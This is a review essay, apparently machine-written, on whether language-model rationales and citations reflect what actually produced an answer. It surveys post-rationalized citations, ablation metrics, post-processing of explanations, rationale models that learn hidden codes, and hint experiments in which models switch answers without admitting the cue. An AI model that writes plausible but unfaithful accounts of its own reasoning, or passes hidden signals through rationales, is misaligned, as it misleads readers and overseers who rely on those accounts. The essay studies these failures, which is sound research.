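# Faithfulness of model-generated rationales and citations, and what post-processing does to it

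## What rationales and citations are supposed to report

Language models often accompany an answer with an account of where it came from, such as a rationale or a citation. A rationale is text generated to give reasons for the answer, and it can come before, with or after the answer. A citation is a marker that links a statement in the answer to a source document or passage. Readers use both to decide how far to trust an answer, and many systems change both before a reader sees them.

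*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that is asked "What is the capital of Germany?" The model answers "Berlin" and cites document 1, which begins "The capital of Germany is Berlin". It may have taken the answer from that document, or it may have answered from memory, meaning what training stored in its weights, and then picked out a document that happened to match. The reader can't tell which happened, because the answer and citation are the same in both cases.

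*How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) describes retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) as a system that couples a retriever with a generator. The retriever finds documents relevant to the question, and the generator, typically a large language model, writes the answer with those documents in its input. Developers use RAG to reduce invented facts and to give the model information newer than its training data. The model still has what it learned in training, so an answer can come from the retrieved documents, from training, or from both. The basis of an answer is whatever actually caused the model to give it, whether a passage, a hint in the prompt or trained memory.

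### Correct citations and faithful citations

A citation is correct if the cited source supports the statement, whether or not the model used that source to produce the statement. It is faithful if it accurately reports what the model based its answer on. In the Berlin example, the citation to document 1 is correct in both versions of the story but faithful only in the one where the model drew on document 1.

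In the other version, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalization, the model settles on an answer without regard to the documents and then cites one that seems to fit. In their example, a second document says that Berlin has the best night-life. A model that answers from memory and then matches on the word "Berlin" may cite that document too, and this citation is neither correct nor faithful. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, describe the citation marker as "a promise about provenance" and point out that nothing on the surface shows when a model has broken it. A reader can catch the night-life citation by opening the document, but can't detect a post-rationalized citation to document 1 this way, because document 1 does say that Berlin is the capital.

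For a statement *s* and a set of retrieved documents *A*, Wallat and colleagues call the citation of a document *a* faithful if three conditions hold:

1. *a* belongs to *A*, so the document was in the model's context.
2. *a* supports *s*.
3. *a* had a causal effect on *s*.

The first condition rules out invented references. The second is citation correctness, which most evaluations check with an entailment model, a classifier that judges whether one text supports another. Only the causal condition distinguishes the two versions of the Berlin story. If that condition fails because the answer came from the model's memory, a faithful model should, on their account, cite itself or omit the citation.

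Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that "causal effect" is abstract, and they derive two testable consequences from it. If someone alters the relevant information in the cited document, the model should change its statement or rely on other evidence. If someone adds irrelevant documents and the answer stays the same, the model should still cite the same document. Their experiment tests the second consequence by planting fragments of an answer in other documents.

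The definition awkwardly makes support a part of faithfulness. Suppose a model misreads a passage, writes something false and cites that passage. The citation accurately identifies the basis of the answer, but the definition counts it as unfaithful because the passage doesn't support the answer. It is easier to reason about the two properties separately, using "faithful" for the causal relation and "correct" for support.

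### Plausible rationales

The same gap exists for written reasons, and interpretability researchers described it before anyone applied it to citations. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) separate plausibility, how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, how accurately it reflects the process that led to the model's output. One of their cases is a system with an extra component trained on human explanations to write its own. Such a component will tend to produce text that people like, but nothing in its training ties that text to the decision.

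They illustrate the harm with a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believes the explanation reflects how the model reached that prediction. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, worse than an obviously poor one, because the judge acts on it.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude from this that people should not rate explanations for faithfulness, a rule that many evaluations break. Anyone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's workings would not need the explanation. People's ratings measure plausibility instead. Measuring whether people work better with the explanations does not test faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking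 highlights and would make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model decided. Comparing explanations with answers that humans have marked as right has a similar flaw, because it rewards the model for matching what people think it should have done.

### Support and cause

*Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen et al., 2023) names two kinds of attribution for citations. Corroborative attribution identifies sources that support a statement, while contributive attribution identifies those that changed what the model produced.

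Their running example is a model that gives the moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometres. A page with that figure corroborates the answer whether or not the model processed the page, and would do the same for any other model that gave that answer. Whether the page contributed to the answer depends on the particular model. They treat training documents as the sources and test for contribution by comparing the model with a counterpart trained without the page. If the counterpart answers "At least 3,000 kilometers", the page contributed, because the content of the answer has changed. If it answers "3,475,000 meters", the page did not contribute, because that is the same length in other units.

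*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) applied the contributive idea to passages in the model's input, where the comparison requires only deleting a passage and running the model again, with no retraining. It also explains why the two kinds of attribution can identify different passages. When a model misreads a fact in its context and writes something false, a search for support may find nothing, while a search for causes will find the passage with the misread fact, which someone needs to correct the answer.

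Researchers disagree about which of the two a citation should provide. Buchmann and Gurevych (2025), in *Citation Failure*, hold that the purpose is corroboration, so a model should cite the relevant document even when it has the same information in memory. On that view, the post-rationalized citation to document 1 is acceptable. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, hold that readers take a citation to mean both that the passage supports the statement and that the passage produced it. They also hold that a passage that merely agrees with a claim lacks confirmatory power.

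That last point seems too strong. Document 1 confirms that Berlin is the capital however the model arrived at the word. A better objection is that a model that answers first and then looks for agreement can pass over a document that contradicts its answer, so a reader can infer little from the citation about what the retrieved documents as a whole contain. Wallat and colleagues add that in law and medicine the documents can be so complex that checking support is hard, so the reader relies more on the assumption that the model used them properly.

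Standard evaluation measures whether sources support the answer. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025) surveys 134 papers on text generation with evidence and sorts 300 evaluation metrics into seven dimensions, including attribution, citation and correctness. None of these dimensions, as the survey defines them, measures whether the source affected the answer. One dimension, preservation, applies to edited output, but it measures how much of the original text survives a revision, and an editor could keep nearly every word while changing what the text reports about the model.

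### Measuring dependence by ablation

Jacovi and Goldberg argue for measuring faithfulness in degrees rather than treating it as a yes-or-no property. Any explanation simplifies the process it describes, so a determined critic can always find an input on which the two diverge. Ablation provides a graded measure by removing part of the input and measuring how much the model's output changes.

The most widely used pair of measures comes from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets in which people have marked the evidence for each answer. ERASER uses the word "rationale" for snippets of the input, so its measures apply directly to cited passages. Let *m(x)* be the probability that the model gives to its original answer when it has the whole input *x*, and let *r* be the cited evidence. Then:

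$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x) - m(x \setminus r)$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x) - m(r)$$

Comprehensiveness is the drop in the answer's probability when the evidence is removed. A high score means the evidence mattered, and a negative score means the model became more confident without it. Sufficiency is the drop when only the evidence remains, so a score near zero is good. The invented figures below illustrate both measures.

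| Case | Whole input | Without cited evidence | Only cited evidence | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obscure fact, stated only in the cited document | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.02 |
| Obscure fact, stated in the cited document and in one other | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| "Berlin" from memory, citing document 1 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| "Berlin" from memory, citing the night-life document | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.02 |

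The measures were designed for the case in the top row. The other three rows have nearly indistinguishable scores, although one may well be a faithful citation and another is not even correct. Sufficiency looks excellent throughout because a model that already has the answer in memory needs no evidence to produce it. Comprehensiveness is near zero in the duplicated case because the model can use the second document when the first is removed. Erasure tests assume that the parts of an input contribute independently of one another, as Jacovi and Goldberg had pointed out, and that assumption fails here.

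Memory causes the same problem as a duplicate document, but it can't be deleted from the prompt. To produce this effect deliberately, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, fine-tuned three open models on a set of cybersecurity documents. They then gave the models prompts that drew partly on those documents and scored each passage's contribution. Three of the four scoring methods use the probability of the response, and their scores shifted downwards after the fine-tuning. When the researchers adapted the methods to detect whether a passage's content was also in the weights, the best result was 0.52, where guessing gives 0.50. A low removal score can therefore mean that a passage is irrelevant, or that it is relevant but repeats what the model had already learned. Abbas and colleagues make the general point that deletion measures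 how much a passage contributes to the likelihood of a claim, not whether the claim originated there.

The scores also mean little without a baseline. On ERASER's movie reviews, DeYoung and colleagues ranked words by importance with LIME, a method that fits a simple model to another model's predictions on altered copies of an input. Removing the top-ranked words, averaged over several cut-offs, lowered the probability of the predicted label by 0.187. Removing words at random lowered it by 0.058, about a third as much.

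Later work has kept the two ideas, calling them necessity and sufficiency. *SelfCite* (2025) scores a citation by how far the probability of the statement falls when the cited sentences are removed, plus how well that probability holds up when only they remain. The probability given the full context appears in both terms with opposite signs and cancels, so the score compares the statement's probability given only the cited sentences with its probability given only the rest of the context.

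A written rationale is harder to test in this way because it is not part of the input, so an experimenter can't delete it. It has to name parts of the input that can be deleted. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) tests such rationales from Anthropic's Claude models, which listed the three input features that they said had mattered most. If the lists were accurate, features named earlier should have had higher measured necessity. For Opus 4.6, the rank correlation between stated order and measured necessity was 0.18 on an advisor-recommendation task and 0.48 on a prompt-monitoring task, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The correlation was 0.57 on both tasks for Sonnet 5, and 0.15 and 0.01 for Haiku 4.5.

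### Four ways to change an explanation afterwards

Post-processing is any change to a rationale or citation after the model has generated it. The Berlin example illustrates its four kinds. In re-ranking, a system samples several answers with their citations, scores each one with an entailment model and keeps the best. In filtering, it deletes whatever fails a test. If the answer cites both documents, for example, it deletes the citation to the one about night-life. In rewriting, an editing model changes the rationale "Berlin is well known as the capital" to "Document 1 names Berlin as the capital". In replacing, the system changes a citation to the night-life document into a citation to document 1.

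All four changes give the reader something easier to defend. Abbas and colleagues observe that the published methods for revising statements to match evidence, or for reassigning citations, aim at better support, which can be achieved whatever the model based its answer on. If the model answered "Berlin" from memory, the rewritten rationale above is clearer than the original but less accurate about how the model reached its answer. Which of these changes keep an explanation true of the answer it accompanies?

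## What selecting, deleting or rewriting an explanation can preserve in principle

Whether an explanation stays faithful after an edit depends partly on how the system produced the answer, and partly on what the editor, a person or a program, can know about the model's basis for it. If the system derived the answer from the explanation, the answer still depends on the original wording, which the reader no longer sees after the edit.

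### Four causal arrangements

In *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) built two kinds of system for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. In the design now called predict-then-explain, the system picks the label and then writes an explanation that starts from that label. In explain-then-predict, one network writes an explanation of the sentence pair, and a separately trained network picks the label from the explanation alone.

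*Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) added two distinctions. A serial-task system feeds the explanation into the step that produces the answer, while a multi-task system uses one model trained to both answer and explain, and never feeds the explanation back. A reasoning model writes its explanation from the question alone, while a rationalizing model also receives an answer to justify. Adding systems that write the answer and explanation in one pass gives four causal arrangements.

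| Arrangement | Designs | Can an edit change the answer? | When to run the answer again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation first, answer depends on it | Explain-then-predict; both serial-task designs | Yes, before the answering step | After every edit |
| Answer first, explanation depends on it | Predict-then-explain; multi-task rationalizing | No | Only to test the explanation |
| Both in one pass | Chat answers with reasoning or citations | Only if generation resumes from the edited words | After an edit to words that precede the answer |
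| Both separately from the same input | Multi-task reasoning | No | Only to test the explanation |

When a model writes its explanation first and a network that reads only the explanation predicts the label, a small edit can remove information the label depends on. In an example from Camburu and colleagues, "A woman is a person" correctly explains both why "A woman is in the park" entails "A person is in the park" and why it contradicts "There is no person in the park". A fuller explanation of the contradiction would add that the park can't be without a person if a woman is in it. Cutting that addition introduces no falsehood, but the network can no longer tell which label to give. If an editor makes the cut after the label has been predicted, the reader sees an explanation that the label did not come from. Restoring the link requires running the answering step on the edited text and accepting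 whatever label results.

In Hase and colleagues' serial-task designs, the answering step also receives the question, so it can answer without using the explanation. *Human Ratings Do Not Reflect Downstream Utility* (Kunz, Jirénius and colleagues, 2022) tested how much such a classifier relied on explanations when answering five-option commonsense questions. After training on human-written explanations, the classifier scored 0.945 with human-written explanations and 0.253 with model-written ones, where guessing gives 0.2. Replacing the explanations therefore clearly changed the answers, even though the classifier still had the questions. Further training on model-written explanations raised the score with those explanations to 0.460.

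In the serial-task rationalizing design, a model writes an explanation for each candidate answer, and a classifier then compares the candidates with their explanations and chooses one. Each explanation is written to support an answer fixed in advance, but it can still influence the choice because it comes before it. A filter that deletes one candidate's explanation before the choice can therefore change which answer the classifier chooses.

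If a model answers before it explains, editing the explanation can't change the answer, but it can make the explanation more or less true. Suppose a model answers "Berlin" from memory but credits document 1. An editor can correct the explanation by writing "from memory", or can make it more convincing but still false by quoting the document. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, call reasoning post-hoc if the model produces it after the conclusion is already guaranteed. They see no strong reason to expect such reasoning to be faithful, since it doesn't change the answer.

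Camburu and colleagues got better explanations from a system that explained before predicting. They marked explanations by hand on the first 100 test pairs, counting only pairs for which the system predicted the right label. They found 34.68% correct for predict-then-explain and 64.27% for their best explain-then-predict system, though label accuracy was lower for the second, at 81.71% against 83.96%. The two systems also differed in how they were chosen, the first for its label accuracy and the second for its explanations, and only the second had an attention mechanism. An explanation counted as correct if it justified the label, which a post-rationalized explanation can do equally well.

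In multi-task reasoning, the same model answers the question and writes the explanation in separate runs on the same input, and neither output is used to produce the other. The explanation may therefore argue for a different answer. Rewriting it to agree with the model's answer removes the visible mismatch without connecting the two runs.

A chat model usually writes its reasoning, answer and citations in one pass, as a continuous text. Later words can't cause earlier ones, but the order alone doesn't show that the earlier words caused the later ones, since the model may have determined the answer internally before writing any of them.

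Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, tested for this by changing one part of the text while holding the rest fixed. They either put wrong numbers into the reasoning or added to the prompt a remark such as "I think the correct answer is", followed by a wrong number. GPT-3.5-Turbo reacted in opposite ways on two kinds of arithmetic:

| Task | Original accuracy | Wrong numbers in the reasoning | Wrong suggestion in the prompt |
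|---|---|---|---|
| Addition of long numbers | 0.782 | 0.764 | 0.228 |
| School word problems | 0.742 | 0.018 | 0.746 |

On the word problems, the answer came from the reasoning, but on addition, the prompt influenced the answer directly and the reasoning had no detectable effect. Bao and colleagues call this second structure common cause, and note that it is hard to spot in the response until the reasoning and answer visibly disagree. An editor who changes the reasoning therefore can't tell by reading whether the model needs to generate the answer again.

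Training can shift a model from one structure to the other. In *Correlation or Causation*, Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025) repeated the tests on DeepSeek-R1, a model trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Its answer depended on the written steps and not directly on the prompt in five of six tasks, compared with two of six for GPT-4. Passing this test means only that one kind of misleading remark had no significant direct effect, so other influences may have gone unnoticed. *CASE* (2026) deliberately trains the answer to depend on the reasoning, using pairs of examples that share a question but differ in reasoning and answer. A model that ignores the reasoning can't fit both. The more successful such training is, the less safe it is to edit the reasoning and keep the old answer.

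### The information limit

Even where an edit can't disturb the answer, the editor still needs to know which explanation is true. Let *Q* be the question with any retrieved documents, *A* the answer, *B* its basis, and *E₁* to *E<sub>N</sub>* the explanations that the model sampled. A selector reads these texts and outputs *G*, which can be one of the explanations, a merged version or a rewrite. Mutual information, written *I*, measures in bits how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. With everything conditional on *Q* and *A*, the information that the samples and *G* together carry about *B* splits up in two ways:

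$$I(B;E_1,\ldots,E_N) + I(B;G \mid E_1,\ldots,E_N) = I(B;G) + I(B;E_1,\ldots,E_N \mid G)$$

The selector has seen nothing of the model except the samples, so *G* adds nothing to them and the second term on the left is zero. The last term on the right can't be negative. Hence:

$$I(B;G) \leq I(B;E_1,\ldots,E_N)$$

This is the data processing inequality, a standard result of information theory. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) applies it to model accuracy, where it implies that processing a model's output can't add information about the correct answer. Here it implies that a text-only selector, however capable, can't add information about the basis. The same limit applies to an entailment model that checks every explanation against the documents, because the documents are part of *Q* and don't show which of them the model used.

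Selection can still improve on a single explanation within this limit, because several samples can carry more information than one, and a good selector can pass on more of it than a single sample would. Raising the limit requires new evidence from the model. Sampling another explanation provides some, but only as another statement by the model. Running the model on altered inputs tests such statements against its behavior. *Walk the Talk?* (2025), for example, changes a concept in a question, measures the effect on the answer, and compares that effect with how often the model's explanations imply that the concept mattered. The remaining way to raise the limit is to examine the model's internal activity.

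### A constructed example

An example with invented figures shows how the selection rule affects what the reader learns. Suppose a system's answers are already fixed, and 60% of them rest on memory and 40% on a document. The model reports the basis of each answer as "memory" or "document", and each report is right 70% of the time, whichever the basis is. The system draws three reports for each answer, and their errors are independent.

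Suppose first that the developers like answers with sources, so the system keeps a "document" report whenever at least one of the three samples offers it. If the basis is a document, this fails only when all three reports are wrong, so it is right with probability 1 − 0.3³ = 0.973. If the basis is memory, it is right only when all three reports are right, with probability 0.7³ = 0.343. Overall accuracy is:

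$$0.4 \times 0.973 + 0.6 \times 0.343 = 0.595$$

That is worse than showing a single report without selection, and slightly worse than ignoring the reports and always writing "memory". The system now attaches a "document" report to 78% of its answers, and about half of those reports are false.

A majority vote does better. It is right when all three reports are right or exactly two are:

$$0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.784$$

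| Rule | Accurate reports | Information about the basis |
|---|---|---|
| One report, unselected | 70.0% | 0.11 bits |
| "Document" if any of three offers it | 59.5% | 0.13 bits |
| Majority of three | 78.4% | 0.24 bits |
| All three reports, the limit for any selector | – | 0.29 bits |

No rule that uses only these three reports can beat the vote's 78.4%. The rule that favours documents preserves slightly more information than a single report but misleads more readers, because they take "document" at face value. A reader who knew the rule would treat "document" as right only about half the time and trust "memory", which is rare but right 95% of the time.

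Filtering has a similar effect. Suppose the system draws one report per answer and shows it only if it names a document. Such reports make up 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 46% of the total, and 0.28 / 0.46, or 61%, of them are accurate. The filter hides the "memory" reports, 78% of which are accurate. The reports the reader sees are therefore less accurate on average than all the reports the model wrote, even though the filter changed none of them.

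The vote's advantage depends on independent errors. If all three samples make the same mistake whenever one does, the vote gives the same result as a single report, and accuracy stays at 70%. Voting can even lower accuracy. Suppose reports are always right on half the questions and right only 40% of the time on the rest, which still averages 70%. On the harder half, a majority of three is right 35.2% of the time, so overall accuracy drops to 67.6%. With more samples, overall accuracy falls towards 50%, because the majority becomes more likely to be wrong on the harder half.

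Shared errors are likely in practice because the samples come from the same weights and the same prompt. A model that has learned to credit a document whether or not it used one will repeat that error across samples. Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, find that larger sampling budgets greatly increase how often a model's reasoning mentions a planted hint, so a true account may be among the samples. The researchers know which hint they planted, but a deployed selector has to identify the true account without information about what the answer was based on.

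### Explanations that are true without causing the answer

*The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024) objects to conflating explanatory and causal faithfulness. An explanation has explanatory faithfulness if it reflects how the model decided. Causal faithfulness also requires the answer to depend on the explanation. An explanation written after the answer therefore can't be causally faithful, but it can still accurately describe how the model decided.

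In *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, the blogger nostalgebraist argues that an answer's dependence on the written reasoning is neither necessary nor sufficient for that reasoning to be accurate. It isn't necessary because one internal process may produce both the reasoning and the answer, as when a question is so easy that the model needs no written steps. In the post's example, a speaker is asked which language people mostly speak in Paris, then forced to say that everyone in France speaks Italian. A speaker who still answers "French" fails the dependence test but has told the truth. Dependence isn't sufficient because the written reasoning could affect the answer through a hidden message that no reader could find.

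This objection is correct, and it means that post-processing can achieve more. In the Berlin case, the correction to "from memory" did not cause the answer, but it is more faithful than the text it replaced. The results of Siegel and colleagues also give little reason to require that the explanation come first. They inserted words into questions and measured whether explanations were more likely to mention the words that shifted the model's answer more. For the largest Llama 2 model on e-SNLI, the correlation was 0.411 when the explanation followed the answer and 0.304 when it came first. On a task about sentences that violate common sense, the correlation was higher when the explanation came first (0.238) than when it followed the answer (0.172).

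They used a correlation because the older test is easy for an editor to game. It checks only whether an explanation mentions an inserted word that changed the answer, so an explanation that repeats the entire question always passes. The same model failed the older test less often on commonsense questions than on e-SNLI (24.1% against 29.3% of cases), but its correlation was much lower (0.083 against 0.411). Its commonsense explanations mentioned most of the inserted words, whether or not they influenced the answer. Post-processing that adds detail could likewise improve results on the older test without making explanations more faithful.

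*Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations for Commonsense Tasks* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) extended the work to 62 models and found this trade-off between models too. Longer explanations named more of the words that had changed the answer, but also more of the words that hadn't. Where models fell on this trade-off often explained the differences between those trained to follow instructions and those that imitate human explanations. Larger models named more of the words that had changed the answer and fewer of those that hadn't.

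Shortening an explanation raises the opposite problem. Zaman and Srivastava argue that an explanation that omits an influential hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, since any short text compresses a computation spread across the whole model. Many explanations that fail a test for mentioning the hint pass other faithfulness tests. Their argument seems right for a summary that readers understand to be partial. It doesn't justify a filter that removes every mention of one kind of basis for an answer, as in the constructed example, because readers will draw conclusions from what is missing.

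Siegel and colleagues add that if a problem has one natural solution and the model is competent, the most plausible explanation may also be the true one, which would favour selecting for plausibility. A selector would then often be right without any information about how the model reached the individual answer, much as always writing "memory" is right 60% of the time in the constructed example. It would be wrong when the model reached its answer in a way people would not expect, which is when an explanation matters most.

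### Pipelines that answer from the rationale alone

Another response is to design the model so that its answer can depend only on the rationale. *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (2016) proposed extracting words from the input as a rationale, which must be short but sufficient for nearly the same prediction as the full text. In these select-then-predict models, a selector picks the words and a predictor receives only those words. Many researchers call the resulting rationales faithful by construction.

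Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, dispute that selected words are informative just because the predictor sees nothing else. In their hypothetical example, a reviewer finds a film about the history of Iran interesting but is disappointed by its length. The selector has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews, so it classifies the review as negative, but it passes on only the word "disappointed", which people find more acceptable. The predictor then outputs "negative". Replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would reverse the result, although the predictor never saw either word.

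*The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (Zheng, Booth and colleagues, 2021) gives a starker example. A hidden classifier reads the whole review and decides whether it is positive or negative. The selector then passes on the first word if the decision is positive and the first two words if it is negative, so the predictor can recover the decision by counting the words. To disguise this, the selector could instead pick the three most positive or most negative words, depending on the decision. The rationale would look sensible but reveal nothing about why the classifier decided as it did.

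Holvoet (2025), in *Investigating Unfaithful Behavior in Neural Rationale Models*, showed that trained systems can learn such codes. The task was to judge whether a document supports or refutes a claim, which is impossible without seeing the claim. A model given only the documents scored 0.56. Holvoet penalised the selector for including any of the claim. The best systems learned to leave it out entirely but still scored 0.80 and 0.78. A separately trained predictor scored 0.49 on the same rationales, so their ordinary meaning did not contain the answer.

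The separate predictor scored 0.84 and 0.81 on rationales from systems trained without the penalty, which suggests that it doesn't merely handle fragments badly. The penalty pushed the systems towards a code, but even without it, some training runs selected only 2% to 4% of the claim and scored between 0.75 and 0.77.

Regenerating the answer after an edit therefore restores the causal link, but the edited text may still not explain the answer. If the selector and predictor share a code, a harmless rewording can change the answer by breaking the code, and an edit that preserves the code can leave the answer unchanged for reasons the reader can't see. Using a predictor trained separately from the selector, as Holvoet did, helps expose this.

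Jacovi and Goldberg would put prediction before selection. In their predict-select-verify scheme, the predictor answers from the full text, the selector picks supporting words, and the predictor runs again on those words alone. The system keeps the selection only if the answer is the same. The selector can't influence the original answer because it runs afterwards, and a matching second answer confirms that the selected words are enough for the predictor to reach it. But Zheng and colleagues prefer rationales that precede the prediction, and they warn that a model may behave arbitrarily on text with most of its words missing.

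The verification step is also a sufficiency test, so the night-life document would pass it whenever the model knows the capital from memory.

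## Experiments on whether written reasoning tracks the answer

Researchers test written reasoning in two ways, and a model can pass either test while failing the other. In a cue test, they add something to the prompt that changes the model's answer, then check whether the reasoning mentions this known cause. In an edit-and-rerun test, they change the reasoning and have the model answer again to see whether the reasoning itself affects the answer.

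### Adding a cue to the prompt

Turpin and colleagues introduced the cue test in 2023. In one version, they reordered the options in a prompt's worked examples so that the right answer was always (A). According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed the pattern but never gave it as a reason. When the pattern pointed to a wrong answer, the models wrote detailed arguments for that answer, and accuracy on a set of tasks fell by as much as 36%.

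*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) applied the test to reasoning models, which reason at length in writing before they answer. It used six kinds of hint on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in these experiments, when a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that omitted the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it.

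*CRoS* (2026), which proposes a training method, gives an example in which a hint makes seven trained models change their answer to a number-sequence problem from 1, which is correct, to 0. The model trained with the proposed method writes that the next number "should be 0 to match the provided answer". Models trained in other ways often build a plausible argument for the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

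Young repeated Chen and colleagues' test on 12 models with public weights. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of six hints, which all favoured the same randomly chosen wrong option. One hint reordered the options and the other five were text. Young counted a case if the model switched to the hinted answer. For the text hints, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint.

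| Text hint | Switched answers | Reasoning acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer by breaking into the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% |

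The overall rate was 69.7%, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained little of the variation. The newest models in the sample date from early 2026, so later models may behave differently.

How often a model acknowledges a hint depends as much on the kind of hint as on the model. Models acknowledged hints that involved cheating more often than hints that appealed to authority or to their own past answers. Young also cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles and acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

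The rates also depend heavily on how researchers word the hints and count acknowledgments. Young found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 74.8% of the time, almost twice the 39% that Chen and colleagues found. Young suggests that more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgment explain the difference. A second classifier, which searched for keywords before consulting three judge models, gave an overall rate of 82.6% on the same cases. It counted 97.3% of responses to the professor hint as acknowledging it, while Claude Sonnet 4 counted 53.9%. The reasoning probably mentioned the professor almost every time, but often didn't present the professor's opinion as the reason for the answer.

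Judge models can be poor at detecting whether reasoning mentions a hint. When Zaman and Srivastava compared their judge model with their own labels, only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. They repeated their main comparisons on reasoning that contained no hint words and reached the same conclusions.

A model may acknowledge a hint in its reasoning but not in its final answer. Young counted keywords and found hint words in about 87.5% of the reasoning sections but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young describes this as suppression, but the prompt asked the models only to select an option, so there was little reason to discuss the hint in a short final answer. Whatever the cause, a product that displays only the final answer hides most of the acknowledgments.

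A cue test checks only whether the written reasoning mentions the planted cue's influence. Even if it does, it may still omit everything else that influenced the answer. The test also can't be used when the prompt has no planted cue.

A model can also raise its acknowledgment rate by mentioning every hint, so Siegel and colleagues used a correlation instead. Their 62-model study introduced a simpler version, phi-CCT, which correlates whether an inserted word changed the answer with whether the explanation mentions that word. Phi-CCT doesn't require the model's probabilities, so researchers can use it on closed models. It accounted for 92% of the variation in the original correlation measure, compared with 6% for a simple mention rate.

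### Contradictory answers without a planted cue

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) looked for unfaithful reasoning without planting cues in the prompts. They asked 15 models 4,834 pairs of questions of the form "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", where answering yes to both or no to both is a contradiction. Each model answered every question ten times.

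In the main example, the question was whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Gemini 2.5 Flash reasoned correctly about hemispheres and answered no. When the question was reversed, it argued that "south" has no real meaning for places so far apart, and again answered no. Over 200 runs of each question, it answered no to the original 99% of the time and to the reversal 63% of the time.

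A pair counted as unfaithful only if it met three conditions:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- The model leaned at least 5% towards yes or no on comparisons of that type.
- The question with lower accuracy was the one whose correct answer went against that lean.

GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate, at 13.49% of pairs, followed by Claude Haiku 3.5 at 7.42% and Gemini 1.5 Pro at 6.54%. DeepSeek-R1 had a rate of 0.37% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.14%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a rate of 1.84% without extended thinking and 0.04%, or two pairs, with extended thinking limited to 1,024 tokens. Increasing the limit to 64,000 tokens raised the rate slightly, because the model began making up reasons for answers it had previously declined to give.

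These figures aren't comparable with the cue-test results, although they look far better. Cue-test rates are calculated only over answers that a hint changed, whereas Arcuschin and colleagues calculate theirs over all pairs, most of which may involve no bias to conceal.

They also acknowledge that changing the order of the names might change which facts the model recalls, in which case the reasoning would faithfully report those facts. Two findings suggest that this doesn't fully explain the results. The models sometimes kept the facts fixed for one question and altered them for its reversal, and measurements of the models' internal activity partly revealed the bias before the reasoning began.

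A filter that checks one response at a time would miss this kind of unfaithfulness, because the argument about the meaning of "south" looks odd only when compared with the earlier argument about hemispheres.

### Editing the reasoning and running the model again

Lanham and colleagues developed the standard set of edits in 2023, using a 175-billion-parameter assistant model and eight multiple-choice datasets. Each edit tests a different way the reasoning might fail to explain the answer.

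| Edit | What it tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the reasoning short and ask for the answer | Whether the answer was settled before the reasoning ended | The reasoning changed under 10% of answers on three science datasets and over 60% on algebra problems |
| Put a mistake in one step and let the model continue | Whether the answer follows from what the steps contain | Tasks ranked almost exactly as in the truncation test |
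| Paraphrase the beginning and let the model continue | Whether the exact wording carries hidden information | Accuracy stayed almost the same |
| Replace all the reasoning with dots | Whether extra computation helps, whatever the text contains | Accuracy did not rise |

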